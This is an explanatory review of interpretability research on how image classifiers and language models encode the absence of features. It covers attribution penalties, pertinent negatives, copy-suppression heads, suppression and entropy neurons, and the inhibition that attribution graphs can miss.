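An attempt to correct a model can fail if an absence the model relies on goes undetected. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

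A known remedy is to penalise the model during training for any attribution that falls on the patch. Normally the penalty applies only to the logit of the correct class, which here is "benign" whenever there is a patch. Hesse and colleagues added the other logit:

training loss = classification loss + λ(|A_benign| + |A_malignant|)

Each A is the attribution inside the patch, adjusted for the patch's area, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows percentage accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

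| Penalty | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 51 |
| Benign logit only | 92 | 41 | 77 |
| Both logits | 89 | 59 | 81 |

With the usual penalty, the model looked largely corrected on images without patches. But it recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions with a patch next to them, compared with 88 percent of those without one. Attribution maps for the "malignant" logit showed strong negative scores on the patch. The model no longer used the patch as evidence for "benign", but it still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant".

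This is probably partly because the split between logits is arbitrary. A patch that lowers the "malignant" logit by 4 shifts the prediction towards "benign" just as much as one that raises the "benign" logit by 4, so if only one logit is penalised, the model can still use the other. A contrastive target, here the "benign" logit minus the "malignant" logit, would give the patch a score of 4 in both cases, so with two classes it would also have exposed the problem.

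Penalising both logits made the bias much weaker but did not remove it. Accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose from 17 to 43 percent, still far below the 88 percent without patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the bias is gone because the model's 81 percent accuracy on images without patches equals that of a model trained on unbiased data. But accuracy on those images doesn't measure how the model behaves when a patch is present, and they also chose λ for the best results on unbiased data.

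The second penalty raised accuracy in two further tests, again measured with the patches moved to malignant images. Accuracy rose from 46 to 64 percent when only half of the training images had the bias, but only from 56 to 60 percent with a transformer.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation needed for training with two classes, and more classes would need more. It is also impossible to add or remove a concept in a photograph without changing anything else, because something has to fill the gap. They therefore checked their interpretation by inserting a coloured patch into malignant images, which lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73 and increased negative attribution from 927 to 1,469. As with the random ImageNet photographs, much of the negative attribution was present even without the concept. All their experiments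 used image classifiers, and they leave language models to future work.

### Pertinent negatives

The earlier paper *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the term "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that must stay absent for the prediction to stay the same. With a handwritten "3", it might be a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a "5".

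This is almost the reverse of a negative attribution, because the feature's absence supports the class. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why a model chose a class mainly wants the evidence in favour.

Their method searches for the smallest addition δ to the input x that changes the predicted class t. It minimises

c × max(z_t − max z_k, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

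where the z's are the class scores for x + δ, and k runs over all classes except t. The first term falls as another class overtakes t, until its lead reaches κ. The next two keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. In the last term, AE is a network trained to compress and rebuild real images. It rebuilds unrealistic images badly, so the term discourages additions that look like noise. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each part.

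Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on digits, brain scans and company invoices that a model had sorted by fraud risk. Experts who reviewed 45 invoices accepted about 95 percent of the pertinent negatives. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was the supplier's absence from a government list of suspect businesses. The additions changed the model's prediction every time, but the search is designed to find additions that do. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful for classes that are easily confused. For very different classes, such as microwaves and aeroplanes, the list of distinguishing absences would be too long to be useful.

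A pertinent negative need not be an encoded absence for the class's own logit. Suppose the logits for "3" and "5" are 5 and 3, and the extra line adds 3 to the logit for "5" and nothing to the logit for "3". The prediction changes to "5", so the line is a pertinent negative, but the logit for "3" stays at 5. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "3" falls from 0.88 to 0.27. On the probability scale, a model therefore encodes the absence of any feature that would raise a rival class's logit enough, even if the model has no negative weights.

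The main objection is that it can be unclear what counts as adding something to an image. In the digit images, black is the background, so lightening a black pixel adds ink. Hesse and colleagues point out that black can carry meaning in a natural photograph, so it is hard to tell whether a model uses the presence of black pixels or the absence of a concept. Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested using the most common colour in a picture as the "no signal" value. A follow-up by largely the same team, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), concedes that addition has no clear definition for colour images. If an object is darker than its background, for example, brightening its pixels makes it disappear, but the method would count this as an addition.

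Luss and colleagues instead define addition in terms of concepts, such as glasses or a smile. Each concept has a function that gives a higher value when the concept is more visible, and the search penalises any change that lowers one of these values. They tested the method on faces, skin lesions and clothing. It avoids the problem of black pixels, but it can only identify absences of concepts that have such a function.

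*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that alters the prediction, so methods for one can serve the other. Allowing only additions is still useful because swapping patches also removes content, which is why the swapping method could not explain the role of the green pixel.

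### What a ReLU hides

Searching for the least activating input also has a weakness, because many networks use a ReLU, max(0, ·), which turns every negative value into zero. Whether a unit's value before the ReLU is −1 or −10, the next layer receives 0. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, therefore question how useful it is to find images that push a unit as low as possible.

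Suppose one image excites a unit by 5 and inhibits it by 6, while another doesn't excite it and inhibits it by 10. The values before the ReLU are −1 and −10, and the unit's output is 0 for both. Without the inhibition, the output would be 5 for the first image and still 0 for the second. A search for the lowest value before the ReLU would choose the second image, in which the inhibition made no difference to the output.

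Hamblin and colleagues also found that the most inhibiting images are often hard to interpret. In the first layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, these images looked like the most exciting ones with the colours reversed. In later layers the two sets seemed unrelated, and people who saw the exciting images could not predict the inhibiting ones.

One proposal is to study maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. The method multiplies the activity of each unit in an earlier layer by the slope of the later unit's activity with respect to it, then adds up the positive and negative results separately. An image is tense if both totals are large in magnitude. For a unit that detects curves, some tense images contained a curve in the preferred direction and, elsewhere, one in the opposite direction. Without the negative weights, the unit would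 respond to images that it should ignore.

The patch experiment by Hesse and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it puts inhibiting patches into photographs that already excite the channel. The objection is also weaker for networks with smoother activation functions, which let some negative values through. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied language models of this type. Setting only the negative values of certain units to zero sharply reduced performance on grammar tests and affected other tasks less.

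Tense images can mislead too. Networks often represent more features than they have units. This is called superposition, and it makes features overlap and interfere with one another. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden units, each output depended only on its own input. With fewer units, unrelated inputs also excited and inhibited an output at once, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The negative weights offset interference and did not indicate which absences mattered. In the later layers of InceptionV1, the same images tended to be tense for many different units, as one would expect if superposition were common there.

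### Inhibitory features in image classifiers

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 internal features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. At that point the class's logit is almost exactly a weighted sum of the features:

y ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each zᵢ is zero or positive, so any feature with a negative weight lowers the logit when it is present, and the logit encodes its absence. The sign is also reliable because the sum is linear, so removing the feature from this layer raises the logit by the size of its score.

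Fel and colleagues found that many features were important because they lowered a class's logit. Most of these were simple features, which include detectors of colours, lines and blurred backgrounds. The main analysis ranked features by the absolute value of their contributions, so it did not distinguish features that lowered the logit from ones that supported the class. An analyst who kept only positive contributions would have missed the features that lowered the logit.

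A hidden unit's activity alone doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to score the hidden units of a ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs, and note that a highly active unit can lower the output. In early layers, channels that made large positive contributions at some places in an image tended to make large negative ones at others. This link was weaker in later layers, where each channel's contributions were more consistently positive or negative. Adding up a channel's contributions therefore hides more inhibition in early layers than in later ones.

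Even a single unit's score can hide inhibition, because positive and negative effects along different routes can cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, examined a unit in a small digit classifier that was active for images of a "3" but contributed little to the logit for "3". They scored all 16,384 routes from the unit to that logit and found strong positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled. They also cite a car detector in InceptionV1. Wheels excite it in the lower part of its field of view and inhibit it in the upper part, while windows do the opposite. The detector encodes the absence of wheels at the top, so whether wheels count for or against a car depends on where they are.

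## Why do language models contain parts that push words down?

Like the image classifier that Fel and colleagues studied, a language model computes each logit almost as a sum of separate contributions. Researchers use these contributions to score each internal component's effect on any word. They have found many components that mainly make particular words less likely. Some make the right answer less likely, which seems an odd result of training.

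### Measuring a component's effect on a word

Most language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. Attention heads add information from other positions. A head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses these weights to write a transformed mixture of what it reads at those positions. Neurons, in blocks called MLPs, work on one position at a time.

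After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of everything the components wrote, c₁ + c₂ + …, along with the token's starting values. The model compares this sum with a stored direction u for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving out some constants, the logit of word w is

z_w = (c₁ · u_w + c₂ · u_w + …) / σ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the residual stream. Dividing by σ is part of a step called LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers at a similar scale.

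Direct logit attribution uses one term of this sum, c · u_w / σ, as the component's score for the word. For example, if a head writes (1, −2), the direction for "love" is (0.5, 1.5), and σ is 2, then the head's score for "love" is (0.5 − 3) / 2 = −1.25. The score leaves out the component's effects through later layers.

It also treats σ as fixed, although removing a component changes σ. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They compared each head's score with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final sum. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. It fell to zero in a version they retrained to work without LayerNorm.

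### Heads that write against the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears once, rather than "John", which appears twice. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of examples, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

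To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, this sharply reduced the right name's lead. They called these name movers because the heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. For two other heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10, the replacement increased the lead. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output, the attended name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

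Another group of heads in the same circuit suppresses the wrong name indirectly, by inhibiting the name movers. These heads make the name movers attend less to "John", so that the name movers copy "Mary" instead. The inhibiting heads don't have to lower John's logit themselves.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model to "hedge". Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. Suppose only two names are possible and the model favours the one it has copied by 3.56 logits. Reducing this lead by 1 logit increases the penalty by 0.05 if the copied name is right and reduces it by 0.95 if it is wrong. The reduction therefore lowers the average penalty if copying goes wrong more than about 5 percent of the time. Copying almost never went wrong in the test sentences, so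 the negative heads appeared to do nothing but harm.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and war", earlier parts of the model predict "love" after "and", because words that have already appeared in a text are likely to appear again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love". This makes "war" more likely without changing its logit.

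Three different measurements support this account. The first concerns what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate how the logits would change if the head attended to a single token. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, the figure was 78.2 percent when the head attended strongly to a token. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a text's earlier words do little to predict.

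The second figure, 95.7 percent, concerns where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues gave the head an artificial input that represented a confident prediction of one token, and calculated how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the head would attend most strongly to the predicted token. But when they recomputed the head's attention on real text using only the predictions of words present in the text, they recovered just 25 percent of the head's effect. This rose to 61 percent when they included related words, such as plurals, and fitted an adjustment for each token.

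The third figure, 76.9 percent, measures how much of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions copy suppression explains. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except lowering the logits of tokens it attended to, and allowed it to do so only for the 5 percent of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

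where D_kept is the average distance between the original predictions and those of the restricted model, and D_removed is the same distance when the head's direct effect is replaced by its average. The measure of distance, KL divergence, is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

The 76.9 percent result depends on the measure. The share explained was 82 percent for head 10.7's average effect on the training penalty, or loss, but 45 percent for the size of its effect on individual tokens, regardless of sign. Parts of the same procedure also preserved over half of the effect of many other heads, although head 10.7 scored highest. There is good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role, but the 76.9 percent figure doesn't measure how often the head does it.

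The result explains the negative scores on the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers it just as it lowers "love". Its negative score is therefore not a sign that the model found evidence against "Mary". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 misread head 10.7 as a "subject suppressor" that lowers "John", the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

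A head can look harmful on one task and still reduce a model's error overall. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 increased GPT-2 Small's average loss on web text and changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. The head made the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improved, so it helps only on average. Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, because the head has nothing to suppress once the copying heads are removed.

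McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in the Pythia family of models, but they did not establish why such heads form. One of their theories is that a model first learns to copy words naively and then develops heads to correct this. They suggested testing this theory by checking when each behaviour appears in versions of a model saved during training.

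### Copying before suppression

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested saved versions of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the same kind of sentence about two names, and counted how often the right name had the higher logit. Accuracy began near 50 percent, fell well below it within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and later rose almost to 100 percent. During the dip, the repeated name, "John", usually had the higher logit.

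The models were not getting worse in general. The 160M model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in all nine additional training runs of this model that Dahiya and Blondin examined, and with new names and sentences. However, the dip concerns a preference between two unlikely words. At the lowest point, the 160M model gave "John" a probability of 0.024 and "Mary" 0.012, and its top prediction was some other token 98.7 percent of the time.

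To find the cause, they selected heads whose removal favored the right name. In the 160M model, these were 21 of the 144 heads. On separate sentences, they then replaced each selected head's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. This raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B.

That shows the heads were harmful, but not that they were copying. Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced only the information that these heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had another name there. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The heads' contribution changed with the name they read, as expected if they copy names.

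The suppressing head developed later. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head that contributed most to the preference for the right name, then traced it back through training. At the lowest point, this head in the 160M model gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the second "John" and had a direct logit attribution of −0.03 for that name. A thousand steps later the figures were 85 percent and −1.34, and by the end of training they were 93 percent and −6.22. Unlike head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, this head lowers the wrong name, so we can see its usefulness on this task.

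They then copied the fully trained head's weights into the same head of the early model and left everything else unchanged. The table compares the early models before and after this change. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the lowest point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
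| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the eventual improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

A single head thus recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. It is not the only cause of the recovery, since accuracy was still 78, 90 and 99 percent when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output in the fully trained models with an average.

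Another experiment shows that the sign of an effect can reverse as a model learns. Dahiya and Blondin ran the model on the usual sentence but, in a few early layers, replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the one from a sentence that had "Alice" there. At the lowest point in the 160M model's training, this improved the logit difference by 0.95, from −0.75 to +0.20. In the fully trained model, it reduced the difference by 4.12, from +3.79 to −0.33. Replacing the residual stream with random numbers of the same overall size had almost the same effects, +0.92 and −4.13, so the effects came from losing the original information, not from gaining the name "Alice". The same random replacement at three other positions also had large effects, but none changed sign.

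A natural explanation is that information about the second "John" is of little use until the suppressing head learns to respond to it. The experiment cannot confirm this because it replaces everything stored at that position at once. The copying heads' role also changed, and in the 160M model the heads that did harm early on eventually became useful.

The effect of the same swap also reversed sign in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-1B, which is from another model family, although the early effect in OLMo was only +0.04. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, disrupting information about the repetition helped early and hurt later, while the head that would later suppress words had almost no effect at first. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models use the same mechanism.

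The order of events fits the theory that suppression develops to correct naive copying, but doesn't prove it, since the training data could also lead a model to learn the two behaviours in that order. Dahiya and Blondin propose changing how copying develops during training and checking whether suppression changes with it.

### Ruling out digits in Sudoku

A suppressing component can also apply a rule. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Each of the model's 729 possible moves is a single token that places a digit in a cell. The model filled 98.4 percent of cells correctly on new puzzles.

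Some attention heads in the middle layers specialised in a particular region, such as the three middle columns. If a 7 was already in one of these columns, the head lowered the logits for placing a 7 anywhere else in that column. If there was no 7, it raised them. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three heads by replacing their outputs with averages:

| Region the head covers | Change for illegal moves there | Change for illegal moves elsewhere |
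|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Middle box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The figures are average changes in the logit. Removing a head raised the logits of illegal moves in its own region and slightly lowered them in a comparable region that it did not cover. Here it is reasonable to say that the model treats a digit's presence as evidence against a move, because the head's effect depends on whether the digit is there and removing the head changes the logits as expected. But the experiment measured logits, so it does not show how many illegal moves the model would make without the head.

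The last layer has 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. They raise the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly equal amounts, so they determine which cell the model fills next but not which digit it puts there. In 98.8 percent of these cases, the correct digit already ranked first after the earlier layers had raised and lowered the candidates.

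This was a small model trained on one kind of puzzle, and rules in ordinary language may not work the same way. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention only weakly suppresses the answer that "not" rules out and mainly builds up the alternative.

### Neurons that lower words

Individual neurons can also lower a token's score. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorted neurons by their direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small group of related tokens, such as years, and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a group, for example tokens containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest.

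Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so raising the logits of half the vocabulary by 1 is equivalent to lowering those of the other half by 1. "Suppression" is a more natural description when a neuron lowers the logits of a few tokens and leaves thousands almost unchanged.

In five versions of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it examined. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found both prediction and suppression neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped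 Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found similar stages, both in ordinary models and in models that repeat some of their layers.

A suppression neuron's activity can be a sign that the word it pushes down is likely. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that push years down were active far more often when the next token was a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain. They would then form an ensemble with the neurons that push years up, and the two groups' errors would partly cancel, giving a better-calibrated estimate. Someone who looked only at the suppression neuron might wrongly conclude that the model had ruled out a year.

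Other neurons push down the word the model has just read. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that, in the OPT family of models, over 80 percent of the neurons that respond to specific tokens push down the token that activates them. This makes sense for predicting text, because the residual stream starts out holding the current word, and a word seldom follows itself.

A component may also push a word down as a side effect of clearing space in the residual stream. Many components share this stream, and some remove what earlier ones wrote by adding its negative. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found six heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer that together erased about 91 percent of the output of one first-layer head. Direct logit attribution scores both the original output and its erasure, even though they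 largely cancel.

For example, after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head scored positively for "bottom" over "top". It scored about the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text to read, so the score did not depend on what the sentence said. A negative score on an erasing head can be equally uninformative. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on varied prompts with different correct answers and checking its score by intervention. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model.

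### Neurons that lower confidence

Some neurons make the top word less likely without targeting any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these entropy neurons, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* described earlier. They write large values into the residual stream, but in directions that contribute almost nothing to the final comparison with words. Their direct logit attribution is therefore close to zero for every word.

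They act through σ, the divisor in the formula for the logit. Large values increase σ, which shrinks every logit. If two words have logits of 4 and 2 and no others matter, the first has a probability of 0.88. Doubling σ reduces the logits to 2 and 1 and the probability to 0.73. The first word still ranks highest, but the model is less confident in it.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by replacing a neuron's activity with its average, once normally and once with σ held fixed. Fixing σ made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's logit according to how common the word is. These neurons move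 the prediction towards or away from the overall word frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the model has little other information.

One use of entropy neurons resembles copy suppression. When a text starts to repeat itself, other parts of the model predict that the repetition will continue, and the entropy neurons make this prediction less confident. As with head 10.7, this makes the model's predictions slightly worse when the copied word is right and improves them by more when it is wrong.

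Baroni and colleagues provide a further check by retraining models without LayerNorm, so that σ no longer varies. Removing the three main entropy neurons from the original GPT-2 Medium increased its loss, but removing them from the retrained version had no effect. The retrained model was also overconfident, although Baroni and colleagues think these neurons' lack of effect may explain only part of this.

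*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. The prompts state a falsehood and then repeat its opening, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The small model Phi-1.5 answered "English", but setting 12 entropy neurons to their average activity changed its answer to "Japanese".

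Such changes were rare. Of the answers that had matched neither the model's knowledge nor the prompt, 2.5 percent switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3 percent when Tighidet and colleagues ablated random neurons. Of the answers that had matched the model's knowledge, as in the Kentucky example, 0.4 percent switched, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. Dividing all logits by the same number cannot change their order, so the switches probably came from the neurons' small direct effects on words whose logits were nearly tied.

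## What do negative links in an attribution graph show?

Direct logit attribution scores a component's effect on a word but doesn't show why the component was active. An attribution graph also traces the earlier steps. Its nodes are mostly internal features that were active on one prompt, and each link has a signed number for how much one node raised or lowered another. A negative link shows that one node inhibited another inside the model, which can happen many steps before the output.

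*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the most widely used version of the method. Its negative links can show inhibition of features that stayed active, but the method can miss inhibition that turned a feature off completely.

### Building the graph

Single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes a graph of them hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to label. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token, out of up to 30 million.

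The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions. To study a particular prompt more exactly, the method adds the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes and freezes the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor σ at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, although it may reach it by different steps.

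With these parts frozen, the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activity of s, and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. The links into t add up to its value before the activation function, which sets the feature to zero if that value is below a threshold. This is gradient times input applied inside the model. The slope cannot change along the way, because everything between the two features is now linear, so the sign error that this method made on the curve 3x − 2x² does not arise here. Activity is never negative, so a link from a feature is negative only when its weight is.

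For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gave "basketball" a 65 percent probability. Features related to basketball had positive links to the logit for "basketball" and negative links to the logit for "football".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20 percent. To rank the nodes, they either take the absolute value of every link or set negative links to zero, then add up the strengths of all paths to the output. Taking absolute values can rank a feature highly even when its two strong routes to the output cancel each other out, while setting negative links to zero gives a score of zero to any feature that only inhibits others.

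In one of their checks, the influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This is good evidence that the graph identifies which features matter to each other, but weaker evidence that the negative links are correct, because the influence scores have no signs.

### Features that drop out

Suppose two features, P and Q, each receive one positive and one negative link, and are active if the sum is above zero.

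| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Positive link | +5 | +2 |
| Negative link | −3 | −4 |
| Sum | 2 | −2 |
| Activity | 2 | 0 |
| Appears in the graph | Yes | No |

The graph shows that something inhibited P by 3. Because Q is inactive, the graph omits it and both of its links, including the −4, which is a stronger inhibition than the one on P. If Q would have lowered the logit for "Paris", then silencing Q made "Paris" more likely, but the graph doesn't show this.

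The size of a negative link also means something different for a silenced feature. Removing the source of the −3 raises P by the full 3, from 2 to 5. Removing the source of the −4 raises Q by only 2, from 0 to 2, because Q's sum rises from −2 to 2 and Q stays at 0 until the sum passes zero.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem when discussing the method's limitations. An analyst who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. But there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from, and relying on the analyst's suspicions gives up part of the method's appeal, its ability to reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of.

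They suggest narrowing the search by comparing two similar prompts to find features that are active on only one of them, or by ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on. Ablating one feature at a time would miss any inactive feature with more than one sufficient inhibitor. For example, if Q received two links of −4, removing either would leave its sum at −2, and it would stay inactive.

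### Inhibition through attention

Freezing the attention weights also hides inhibition that works by changing where an attention head attends. The graph includes the information a head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit for "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting step, in which the model attends to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945.

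An attribution graph of the name task that Wang and colleagues studied would have the same gap. It would show the name mover heads copying "Mary", but it would have no negative link to show that other heads had stopped them from attending to "John". The absence of negative links is therefore weak evidence that no inhibition took place.

### Known and unknown names

The best-known case of inhibition found with these graphs concerns whether a model answers a question or says it doesn't know. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

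Haiku had no information about the name Michael Batkin. Asked which sport he plays, it guessed "Pickleball" when it was just continuing a text. As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features active in almost any conversation with the assistant had positive links to this group, so it appears to be on by default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features increased its activity further. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since they received input from the words of the name and from a general feature for first names.

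This graph shows why Haiku apologized, but it cannot show what would have prevented the apology. When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku correctly answers "Basketball". A graph of that answer would normally leave out any "can't answer" features that had become inactive. Lindsey and colleagues already knew about these features from the Batkin prompt, so they could trace the links into them on the Jordan prompt. All of them were inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. They received negative links from features for known entities and known answers, which features related to Michael Jordan had activated.

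Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features' activity in Haiku itself. Raising the "known" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Both results fit the proposed inhibition.

Other results fit less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, so Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism. Very large changes may affect the output through routes that hardly matter at normal activity levels.

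The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't do so confidently. Raising the "known" features made it invent an answer instead. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, and lowering them far enough made Haiku decline to answer. A familiar name can apparently inhibit the "can't answer" features even when the model lacks the answer, although this explanation rests on a single example.

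Earlier, independent work by Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features affect a model's assessment of whether it can answer. This makes it more credible that such features exist, but the particular chain of negative links comes from the work on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from their successes, and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

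### Looking across many prompts

A map of the connections between features on all prompts includes inactive features, because the weights exist whether or not a feature is active. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying the direct weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

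score = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

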